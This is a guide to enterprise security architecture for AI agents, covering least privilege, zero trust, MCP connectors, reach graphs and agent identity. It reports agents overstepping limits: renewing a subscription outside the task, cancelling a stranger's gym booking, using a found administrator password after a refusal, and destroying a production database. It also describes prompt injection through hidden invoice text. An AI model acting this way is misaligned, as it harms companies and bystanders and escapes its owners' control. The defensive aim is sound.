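# Enterprise architecture principles for deploying AI agents that can reach many connected systems

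## What an enterprise AI agent is and why its access is hard to limit

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as paying the invoices that arrived this morning. The model chooses a step, has other software perform it, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it judges the task finished. Companies connect agents to email, databases, payment services and source code for this kind of work.

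Security architects have established methods for limiting employees and for limiting programs, but neither set fits agents very well. An agent works at a program's speed and holds a program's credentials, but no developer specified its steps in advance. It can therefore combine individually permitted actions into a result that nobody approved.

### The parts of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for a user by calling tools in a loop. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a record or submitting a payment. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. To carry out this one request, the agent searches the mailbox, retrieves several messages and writes to local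 storage.

The model at the centre of an agent, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. Software called the harness connects the model to its instructions, its tools and an execution environment, which is the laptop, server or container where the work runs. On each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task, the standing instructions and a description of every available tool. The model returns a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The harness then makes the call, using a credential (a key or token that proves to the other system who is calling), and adds the result to the text the model will read next. Many agents also have a memory, which carries notes from one step or task to later ones.

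Most of what an agent can do depends on parts other than the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. If the harness runs on an employee's laptop and can execute shell commands, the laptop's controls and stored credentials determine what those commands can do. Switching to a better-behaved model does not change the agent's access if the credentials and network stay the same. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* points out that some agents can also start other agents for parts of a task. Each of those agents needs tools and credentials too.

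### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and one outside service. Developers used to write a separate link for every pair of AI application and service, so ten applications and fifty services could require up to 500 pieces of code. With a common standard, each application and each service needs only one, or sixty in all. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), describes MCP as a way to connect AI assistants to the systems that hold a company's data.

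The provider of a service runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools. The harness contains an MCP client, which fetches the list and sends the calls. The announcement of the standard's current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample call, a short message that names the tool "search" and passes it one argument, the word "otters". A call that pays a supplier has the same form. The new version also repeats the tool's name in the message header, where a gateway (a checkpoint outside the model that allows, refuses or records each tool call) can read it without opening the body.

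MCP has spread quickly. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, but that includes downloads by automated builds as well as developers, so it is a poor measure of how many agents are in use. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, calls MCP the de facto standard and says it is used in production systems as well as experiments.

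For access control, the ease of connection probably matters more than the download count. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), a connector takes a few seconds to configure. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, after which employees receive it at their first login through the groups they already belong to. Integration used to take weeks of programming, which gave somebody a chance to ask what access the link really needed. That delay is gone, and the protocol has no other check to replace it. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the MCP specification states that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety and leaves them to the people who build the clients and servers.

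### An invoice agent with eight tools

Take a fictional company whose accounts department runs an invoice agent. The agent handles 400 invoices a day and has eight tools.

| Tool | Use in invoice work | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Collect invoices and suppliers' messages | Reads |
| Send email | Ask a supplier for a missing detail | Sends text outside the company |
| Read purchase orders | Compare the invoice with what the company ordered | Reads |
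| Read vendor records | Check the supplier's name, terms and bank account | Reads |
| Edit vendor records | Enter a supplier's new address or bank account | Changes records |
| Submit payment | Pay the invoice | Moves money |
| Query the document store | Find a contract or delivery note | Reads |
| Run jobs on a shared automation server | Turn a scanned invoice into text | Runs code on a machine that other departments use |

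A scanned invoice with no discrepancies takes five calls: read the mailbox, run the conversion job, read the purchase order, read the vendor record, and submit the payment. But nothing in the harness enforces that order. Eight tools allow 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 different sequences of five calls, and each call could also use different amounts, recipients or search terms. All the actions and sequences an agent could try in pursuit of its goal make up its search space. Most of these sequences are pointless and many would fail, but no one at the company has gone through them, and reviewing the eight tools one at a time covers very few of the combinations. An agent's reachable surface is everything open to it, directly or through something else it can use. Here it extends beyond the eight tools, because the automation server has connections of its own.

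### The same invoice handled by an employee, a program and an agent

OpenAI's guide compares three ways of processing a supplier's invoice, all of which lead to the same payment if the invoice is in order. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules for validation and payment, and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

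In the guide's example, the invoice agent then discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would stall invoice processing. An employee would recognise renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior. A conventional program would stop because no rule covers renewal. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task, and try to pay for it.

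Suppose the fictional company's agent renews the subscription to the signing service. The agent's credential is valid, the signing service is already a supplier on file, the amount is below the payment limit, and the payment service routinely accepts the agent's requests, so every component permits the payment. But a renewal is a contract, and nobody with the power to bind the company decided to sign one. The payment system checks the payee and the amount, not whether the company wants the service for another year. OpenAI therefore sets the limit at the level of the task. Renewing a subscription is outside the task of processing invoices and should wait for approval from someone other than the agent.

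The example is invented, and its employee has better judgment than some real clerks, who renew things they should not. A careless auto-renewal rule will also do so every year without any AI. But the comparison does show how the agent fails. The program stops because it cannot get around the obstacle, while the agent can. This ability to work around obstacles makes the agent useful when an invoice is incomplete, but it also leads the agent to buy a subscription.

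### Least privilege and zero trust

The principle of least privilege has been computer security's general answer to excessive access for half a century. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the NSA. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder gave it its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or error. They listed seven other principles, including complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Levchenko (2017) still taught from the original page in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides.

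Corporate networks long relied on a firewall to keep outsiders out, and anyone who had logged in could reach a great deal. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide for enterprise security architects published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, removes the trust that comes from being inside the network. The system decides on each request separately, grants the least privilege needed, and is designed on the assumption that an attacker is already on the network. The architecture covers applications and other non-human requesters as well as people, so it applies to agents as it stands.

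An agent's access is hard to limit because the permissions it needs depend on its task, which can change. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, and a reviewer can read its code to check whether it needs the permissions its developer chose. An agent works from a natural-language request that may change, and it has no fixed program to review. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then it has read text on the page that an outsider may have written, so it is risky to let its accumulated context determine the new permissions. Clearing the context avoids this risk but loses the agent's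 earlier work.

The invoice agent faces the same problem many times a day. It does not need to edit vendor records for an ordinary invoice, but it does when a supplier has changed banks, and it learns which case applies by reading the invoice. The easiest solution is to grant the agent all eight tools for every invoice. This is standing access, permission that stays in force whether or not the current task needs it, and least privilege is supposed to prevent it.

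Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a language model that decides which of an agent's actions are proper. They imagine a monitor built on such a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time, and observe that an attacker can exploit the remaining one per cent. If each of 400 invoices a day called for one such refusal, the monitor would let through four unauthorised requests a day on average, and an attacker who found a wording that worked could use it again.

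Fixed checks outside the model avoid that weakness, but they have to test the right thing. Zero trust, as companies usually practise it, checks that a request really comes from the invoice agent and that the agent may use the payment service. The subscription renewal passes both checks. Rose and colleagues' scheme allows a company to add the task to its access rules, but somebody would first have to describe the task precisely enough for software to test a payment against it.

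### Mistaken agents and manipulated agents

An agent can do harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. An agent may also misread a vague instruction. The subscription renewal is another such case, since the agent was trying to keep invoices moving.

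In other cases someone steers the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent reads. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The agencies describe a phishing email whose text persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The invoice agent could receive a supplier's PDF containing an instruction in white type to replace the bank account in the vendor record before paying. Text or data is untrusted content if someone without authority over the task could have written it, which is true of almost everything an accounts mailbox receives.

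Telling an agent to ignore instructions in what it reads does not work well, because it often needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is outside text that has to change the agent's behaviour. An invoice also contains legitimate instructions, such as to pay within thirty days and quote a reference number. On their account, a harmful instruction differs from a useful one in where it came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at identifying the source.

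Manipulation can also come from the principal, meaning the person, program or agent that the system recognises as making the request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider had no right to order this. A filter on incoming documents would not have caught the instruction, because it was part of the principal's request.

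An agent can harm the company through the same tool calls whether it makes a mistake or a fraudster deceives it. For example, a wrong account number may enter the vendor record because the agent misread a smudged scan or because a fraudster supplied it. A rule that holds any payment to an account changed that day stops the payment in both cases, while screening documents for hidden instructions helps only against the fraudster. This is a good reason to limit the agent's actions first. The cause matters more afterwards, because a clearer task description may prevent a repeated mistake, but a fraudster can try again with a differently worded invoice.

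### The guidance of 2026

Two documents from 2026 apply these older ideas to agents. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre issued joint guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, including those who build, sell or run agents. The agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, including NIST's zero trust guidance, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. OpenAI's guide for chief information security officers and other technical decision-makers followed in August. It also starts from zero trust and identity management. OpenAI sells agents, and the guide is meant to help companies adopt them, which may be why its opening example is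 an agent that pays invoices. That use fits poorly with the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

Private companies are not required to follow any of this guidance. NIST makes its zero trust publication voluntary for non-government bodies, the agencies describe their material as general, and OpenAI's guide is a vendor's advice to customers. The agencies and OpenAI also rely largely on hypothetical scenarios. Christodorescu and colleagues come closer to field evidence with eleven case studies of attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Copilot and the coding agents Devin and Claude Code.

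## Mapping every system the agent can reach and closing unneeded routes

An agent can take any route that works. Nothing in the loop of model, harness and tools separates the routes a designer intended from those left open by accident, unless the company builds that separation. The architect should therefore assume that the agent may use anything it can reach, including a password forgotten in a shared folder or a website function that its developers neglected to protect.

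### A gym booking and a stray password

In an Australian case that became public in August 2026, a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, adds that the agent could not reverse the removal. The directorate treats the case as specification gaming because the man had not approved the means.

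The gym's booking system lacked one check, so customers could cancel each other's places. The gym never meant to allow this, and the man never asked for it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that OpenAI models under test had reached the production systems of another company, the AI platform Hugging Face, in July 2026.

News reports are not enough to estimate how often agents take such routes, but *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measured how often database agents took one of them, a stored administrator password. The agents had a restricted login, but a configuration table held an administrator's name and password. Over 4,032 trials, agents queried that table in 384, saw the password in 106 and used it in 24. Eighteen of those uses came in a single task, a change to the database's structure that the restricted login could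 not make. After the database refused the change, the agent looked through the production tables, found the password and made the change as administrator.

In the other 82 trials the agent saw the password but did not use it. All 24 uses came from two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and a larger model might do better or worse. A low count of uses is weak reassurance, because the agents may not have seen the password. In another task of the same experiment, no agent saw or used it in 288 trials, but in 127 of them the agent tried to log in under guessed names such as "admin" and "root". The database refused every attempt. Nobody can predict which run will turn up the password, so a map of the agent's reach should include everything the password opens.

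### Reachable surface, effective blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. One is the reachable surface, which covers the data, systems and actions open to an agent, as well as the destinations it can send information to.

The effective blast radius is the harm an agent can still cause with all enforced controls in place. Instructing the agent not to email salary data does not reduce the blast radius, because nothing enforces the instruction. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision from a person or a control outside the agent.

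OpenAI illustrates the difference with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot disclose data through replies on its own. But it has still read the records, and the data can leak if the agent has another way to send it.

Three changes to the fictional company's invoice agent affect the measures differently. The table assumes that the worst action the agent can complete is paying a fraudster.

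| Change | Reachable surface | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a route to personnel records | Smaller | Smaller | Same |
| Have a person approve any payment to a changed bank account | Same | Smaller | Smaller |
| Keep copies from which staff can restore vendor records | Same | Smaller | Same |

A limit on each payment does not restrict how many wrong payments the invoice agent can make. If nobody has to decide anything between the first payment of the day and the last, it can make up to 400, each under the limit.

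### Drawing the reach graph

Most companies keep lists of who has direct access to each system, but these lists don't show what an agent can reach through those systems. The analyst firm KuppingerCole describes a personal agent that invokes an agent inside a purchased application, which then triggers a workflow in a third system. Privileges chain across the three, and each may keep its own audit trail. KuppingerCole recommends a graph of people, agents, applications, permissions and actions that also records who owns each agent and who delegated authority to it.

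The security vendor Pillar Security lists the lack of a map of the systems an agent can reach as a risk in its own right. Its *Insufficient Understanding of Agent Reachable Graph* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that turns out to have access to the HR database through a shared MCP server.

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join them. Here the nodes are agents, tools, credentials, services and stores of data. Four kinds of edge are enough for most deployments:

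| Edge | Example |
|---|---|
| Can call | An agent calls a payment tool |
| Holds a credential for | A server stores a key to a database |
| Can delegate to | An agent starts a second agent for part of the task |
| Can write what another reads | An agent edits a record on which another agent acts |

The architect starts with a set that contains only the agent. In each round, the architect adds every node that is one outgoing edge from a node already in the set, and stops when there is nothing new to add. The final set, together with the actions and destinations its tools allow, is the reachable surface.

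The edges from a credential should show everything it opens, which is often far more than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected through one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools, so a map that recorded only "reads issues" would leave out nearly all of the agent's reach.

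The last kind of edge needs a separate mark. When one agent writes a file that another reads, the first can influence how the second uses its permissions but does not acquire them. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping two separate graphs, one for delegated authority and one for where content comes from and where it can flow. A tool appears in both, because the agent needs authority to call it and the text the tool returns may steer the agent. One drawing with two colours of line would also show which systems the agent can operate and which it can affect only if another system acts on what it reads.

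Configuration records will not show every route. *AI Agent Blast Radius*, a page by the network isolation vendor Zentera, recommends checking direct network connections, tools, services shared by several projects, other agents that this agent can invoke, and credentials on the machine that work elsewhere. It also recommends running a program inside the agent's environment that tries to connect to other systems and should reach only those on the declared list. This test finds undocumented open connections, but it will not find a database that the agent can reach only through another server, so somebody still has to ask that server's owner what the server can reach.

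The final step is to mark the effects that nobody can reverse. Payments and deletions are obvious candidates. Reading data is easier to overlook because it changes nothing in the system, but a company cannot take information back once an outsider has it. OpenAI suggests also marking effects that are costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards.

### The invoice agent's nine systems

For the invoice agent, the procedure takes five rounds.

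| Round | What the edges add | Systems in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight tools | 0 |
| 2 | Email, purchase orders, vendor records, payment service, document store, automation server | 6 |
| 3 | Credentials stored on the automation server | 6 |
| 4 | HR database, customer database, cloud storage | 9 |
| 5 | Nothing new | 9 |

The eight tools touch only six systems because two of them use the email system and two use the vendor records. A review of the tool list would find only those six. The other three systems appear because other departments have left credentials on the automation server for their own jobs. If the invoice agent's jobs on that server can run any code, they can use those credentials to reach personnel records, even though nobody at the company decided to give the agent that access.

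Irreversible effects include payments, sent emails and the deletion of cloud files that have no other copy. Staff can correct an edit to a vendor record, but they may not be able to recover a payment that went to the altered account, so the map should mark the edit and the payment as a pair. An agent can send salary data out of the company with just two calls, one that runs a job to read the HR database and one that sends an email.

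With eight tools, the agent can make five calls in 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences. A ninth tool would raise the number to 59,049, while giving the agent only three tools for an invoice would cut it to 3⁵ = 243. A reviewer who spent one minute on each sequence would need about four hours for the 243 and 546 hours for the 32,768. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) makes the same point about skills, the packaged abilities that developers add to agents. Where most of *n* skills can feed one another, the number of paths with *k* steps can grow in proportion to *nᵏ*, so checking each skill on its own covers a shrinking share of what they can do together. The paper's experiments used simulated effects in a controlled setting.

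Such counts show how fast the possibilities grow, but they do not measure risk. Three tools that read purchase orders, read vendor records and query the document store allow 243 sequences, none of which can move money. Tools that edit vendor records, submit payments and send email allow the same number, but two calls from that set are enough for fraud. A job on the automation server also counts as one step, although it could copy an entire database. The effects marked on the map are therefore more useful for setting priorities than the number of sequences.

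### Permissions that combine across agents

Even a single agent can make a series of calls that are each within its permissions but have a combined effect beyond what the company authorised. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation. A system that checks one call at a time does not detect it.

Dividing the work between agents does not close a route if one agent relies on data that another can change. Suppose the company replaces its invoice agent with two, one that edits vendor records and one that submits payments. A reviewer might approve each of them because neither can both change a bank account and move money. But the paying agent reads the records that the editing agent writes. If a forged letter leads the editing agent to enter a new account number, the paying agent will send the next payment to that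 account even though it is working correctly.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) states that when a system's checks depend only on the state of its data, and not on who is acting, a group of agents can reach exactly what one agent with all their permissions could reach. Splitting the permissions among several agents therefore doesn't increase the danger. The mistake is to review the agents one by one and assume that the group is safe because each agent was approved.

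The same paper proposes separation of duty, a rule that an agent may not request an action if it created the conditions for that action. In the invoice case, the payment service would refuse a request from any agent that had changed the payee's account. The fraud could still succeed if one agent changed the account and another made the payment. The fraudster would have to deceive only the first agent, because the second makes payments as part of its normal work.

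*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) sets out a pre-deployment method for finding what becomes possible when an identity's permissions are combined with those of the agents it can influence. Parisel's "least autonomy" covers these combinations, while least privilege is limited to what one identity can access.

The method places every resource on a tree of the company's divisions and measures how far apart two resources are. If the smallest division that contains both lies at depth *D*, their distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, at depth 1, so the distance is 1/8 before a sensitivity factor of 1.75 raises it to about 0.22. Two sensitive resources within finance, at depth 2, are only about 0.05 apart.

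One agent influences another, in this model, if it can write something the other reads or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because a reply can carry instructions back. The model keeps the link only if the permissions it connects span at least a distance that the company has chosen. It then adds up the permissions of all the agents along each path of links and looks for three patterns:

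- An agent that can approve access influences the agent that would use the access.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that approves it.
- Influence connects two areas that policy is supposed to keep apart.

Parisel tested the method on a fictional company with ten agents, 18 resources and six cases. In one case, a requesting agent writes evidence to a queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue before releasing what the first agent requested. Each agent stays within the individual limit, so reviewing them separately would pass both, but the method flags the pair. Parisel chose the permissions, approval links and threshold so that the six cases would come out differently, so the example confirms that the definitions work as intended. It doesn't measure how often the method would miss combinations or raise false alarms in a real company, which Parisel leaves to future work.

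The distance measure also ignores what an agent does to a resource. It reflects only how far apart two resources are in the organisation, so reading a record and deleting it are at distance zero. In the invoice case, if the editing agent and the paying agent both work entirely within finance, the distance between them is at most 2/32, or 0.0625. Applying the threshold of about 0.22 from Parisel's example would drop the link between them and miss the fraud. A company with only a few agents can avoid this by drawing every link and using distance, if at all, to decide which links to examine first.

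*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related problem, in which agents combine pieces of information. The researchers divided protected records among several agents, much as one might split the access code 1234 into 12 and 34. Another agent joined the pieces and proposed sending the result to a forbidden destination. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the pieces together let through none. Both checks allowed the same 459 of 480 legitimate uses.

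Zhang and colleagues built the fragments so that each would pass the first check, so the 413 demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how common it is. When models wrote the messages themselves, the fragments formed the forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases, and the combined check blocked all three. However, when the records were spread over as many agents as possible, the combined check failed to identify the protected record in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was present, and the actions went ahead by default.

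### Closing routes the task does not need

Much of the access on a finished map will be unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which identities used 1 per cent of their permissions, and another finding that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. This excess existed before any agent was introduced. Employees and fixed programs mostly leave spare permissions unused, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try them.

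The easiest fix for the invoice agent is to move scan conversion from the shared automation server to a small converter that holds no credentials. The agent can then reach six systems instead of nine and still do all its invoice work. Other routes need a barrier because the systems behind them have to stay connected.

An **outbound allowlist** names the destinations that software may contact, and a firewall blocks all others. The converter needs no internet connection, so its list can be empty. OpenAI's guide warns about agents that can run shell commands on a machine with unrestricted outbound access. A gateway may block a tool call, but a short script can bypass the gateway and contact the same destination directly. An allowlist closes that route, but it does not check what the agent sends to permitted destinations. The invoice agent's list has to include the company's email system, which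 delivers to anyone. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also notes that an outdated allowlist can leave an agent with access beyond its intended privileges.

**Isolated execution.** The agent's code runs in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files for the task, so a harmful command cannot affect the host or other tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as part of least privilege. It recommends that cloud platforms supply environments with restricted file and network access, and that companies deploying agents make sure the agents do not have excessive access to the host. The joint guidance adds that an isolated agent should have no write access to logs, because it could otherwise delete the evidence of its own mistake.

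**Separating test and production systems.** Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of it. The test environment needs credentials that production systems reject, and preferably no network route to them, because a label on the screen will not prevent this mistake. A test copy of the payment service should have no connection to a bank, so that a mistaken payment transfers no money.

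**Segmentation** divides the internal network into zones, with a check at each crossing, to limit how far a problem can spread. The joint guidance describes an agent that sorts customer support requests and relies on a third-party scheduling component. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent to reach account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates the agents from one another. The guidance recommends placing high-risk agents in their own domains. An agent that pays suppliers would count as high-risk.

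**Some shared services have wider access than their callers.** The automation server is one of these. When a program with broad rights carries out a request from someone with fewer, security specialists call the program a confused deputy. An agent can also become one. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company-wide coding agent that runs on the company's own credentials, so an employee with no access to a repository can get its contents by asking the agent. The remedy is for the service to act with the caller's rights instead of its own. A job that the invoice agent starts would then fail if it tried to open the HR database, even on the shared server.

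Zentera proposes a test for any service that two projects can both reach. If the service sits outside the boundary that the enterprise controls and inspects, every exchange through it should pass through a narrow, inspected interface or need a person's approval. A service that fails this test connects the two projects, even if the network diagram shows them as separate. Zentera says ticketing systems, chat platforms and file stores usually fail when first assessed, but gives no figures.

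### What network limits and permission limits each miss

A network limit determines which systems an agent can contact, while a permission limit governs what it may do when it makes a request. Zentera argues for setting the network limit first, because permission checks fail through misconfiguration and stolen credentials, neither of which opens a new network route. Zentera sells network isolation, so it has a commercial interest in this order, but the argument for having both limits is sound because they usually fail for different reasons.

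Comparing four routes open to the invoice agent shows where each limit works. In this comparison, the company applies both limits to the agent and leaves the automation server unchanged.

| Route | Network limit | Permission limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent connects to the HR database under its own login | Stops it | Stops it |
| Agent finds an administrator's password and connects to the HR database | Stops it | Misses it |
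| Agent pays to renew the document-signing subscription | Misses it | Stops it only if the permission describes the task |
| Agent runs a job on the automation server that reads the HR database | Misses it | Misses it |

The last route gets around both limits because the server connects from its own place in the network with its own credential, so the agent's firewall and permissions don't apply. Zentera acknowledges that unmapped intermediaries can make network limits fail. They are just as much a problem for permissions, so a company that relies on the two layers being independent may find that one forgotten server bypasses both. The company can find this route only through the map and has to close it at the server.

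An agent can sometimes use a password it finds without needing a new connection. In the database experiment, the administrator's login opened the same database the agent was already using. The agent needed that database for its task, so no network rule could have blocked the second login without also stopping the work. Removing the password from the table would have been enough to prevent that login.

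A network limit is stronger than permissions for systems the agent never needs, because it holds even if every password leaks. The network has to stay open to the systems it does need, so permissions must limit what the agent can do there. For example, the invoice agent needs the payment service for almost every invoice, and a firewall can't distinguish a supplier's bill from a subscription renewal.

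### When to redraw the map

A map shows only what the agent could reach when the map was made, so it has to be updated as access changes. OpenAI's guide calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. In one of its examples, a connector approved as read-only gains the ability to write after an update. Writing should stay blocked until the connector's owner has reviewed the new action. Parisel's procedure likewise repeats the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

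The invoice agent's reach can grow even when its own settings stay the same. Another department may store a new credential on the automation server, or a second agent may begin to read the vendor records, and the invoice agent's owner may not hear about either change. The company should therefore recompute the whole graph on a schedule as well as after known changes. The joint guidance recommends a similar routine for identities, in which the company periodically compares its register of agents with the agents actually running.

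Frequent recomputation is practical only if software collects the edges. KuppingerCole advises connecting the graph to the systems that already manage identities, privileged accounts and application settings, and warns that the graph will otherwise become another isolated inventory. Those systems can report a new credential or permission on the day it appears. They are less likely to detect when one agent starts acting on a file that another agent writes, so the owners of both agents will have to record that link themselves.

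## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an existing login. An employee pastes a password into the agent's settings, or a developer reuses a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, reports that people commonly let agents use their personal and work credentials. Every system then treats the agent as the login's owner.

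Suppose the invoice agent worked under the accounts manager's login. The manager can also approve budgets and open staff expense claims, so the agent could do both, although it needs neither to handle invoices. The payment log would show the manager's name beside every payment. If one went to a fraudster, an investigator could not tell whether the manager or the agent had made it, and the manager could deny making it. Security specialists call the ability to rule out such a denial non-repudiation, and NIST names financial transactions as an area that requires it.

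A service account shared by several programs also hides which one acted. It is hard to shut off because changing the password interrupts every program that uses it. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that shared secrets make revocation slow and incomplete. An agent that runs under an employee's account on their laptop issues commands with that employee's name and permissions, even if nobody gave it a password.

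### The confused deputy in a procurement department

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an organisation whose agent handles procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent modifies contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly, and no alert goes off.

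Like the shared automation server, the procurement agent is a confused deputy, because it uses its own broad rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. The attacker does not need the agent's password, because the agent makes the calls itself. The financial system receives a valid request from a program that is allowed to approve payments, so its log entries look legitimate, which delays detection.

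The log in this scenario is accurate, since the agent did approve the payments. A separate login for each agent would therefore not have prevented the fraud. Before paying, the financial system also needed information identifying the party the agent was acting for. If the request had identified the compromised tool as its origin, the system could have refused it with a simple rule, because low-risk tools are not authorized to order payments.

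### What an agent's identity should include

OpenAI treats an agent's identity as several facets rather than one credential. An investigator needs all of them to reconstruct a payment.

| Facet | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Software | The versions of the model, harness and connectors |
| Running instance | The process on a particular server that made the call |
| Task | Paying invoice 2214 |
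| Session | The connection through which the harness worked |
| Person or system it acts for | The accounts clerk who asked for the payment |

The software facet is usually a bill of materials, which lists components and where they came from. If a connector turns out to contain malicious code, the company can use this list to find every agent that used that version. Identifying the running instance matters if the company operates ten copies of the invoice agent and an intruder has altered one.

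Each agent also needs a human owner. Microsoft recommends naming a person responsible for approvals and incident response, and writing down what the agent may do and why. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and having every system refuse any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. Such a registry would also block an agent that a department set up without telling anyone, at least on systems that check it.

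Security architects have not settled how long an agent's identity should last. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether the identity data should be fixed or change with each task. Microsoft advises keeping the identity stable and limiting how long permissions last. This seems better for the invoice agent, because a new identity for each task would add 400 names a day to the registry, and the owner would struggle to see a pattern across them.

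### Proving which program is calling

A program cannot prove its identity with a password and a phone as a person can, so developers have traditionally stored an API key, a long string of characters, in a file beside it. Anyone who copies the file can use the key. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call static keys an antipattern for agents because the keys do not identify who is using them, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

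The draft recommends workload identity instead. A workload is a running piece of software, and the platform it runs on verifies its identity. When the invoice agent starts, a provisioning service collects evidence about it, such as which server it runs on and whether its code matches the approved version. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the service issues a credential that links the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential is short-lived, and the service repeats the check before renewing it, so nobody has to store a permanent password for the agent.

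SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is the most established system of this kind. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the company, and a path within it, such as finance/invoice-agent. The agent proves it owns the identifier with the matching private key, which it never sends to the other system.

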